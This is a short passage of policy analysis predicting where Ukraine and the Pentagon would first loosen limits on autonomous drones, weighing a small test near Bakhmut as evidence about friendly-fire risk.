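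If the explanation is right, Ukraine will probably relax its rule first at sea or over military sites inside Russia, where few of its own people are at risk. The Pentagon will probably first approve long searches over open ocean, away from allied ships. The test near Bakhmut counts slightly against the explanation because Ukrainian soldiers were nearby, but it involved only ten drones. If Ukraine began to use such drones routinely along its own front, that would be much stronger evidence that military need can outweigh the danger to its own side.
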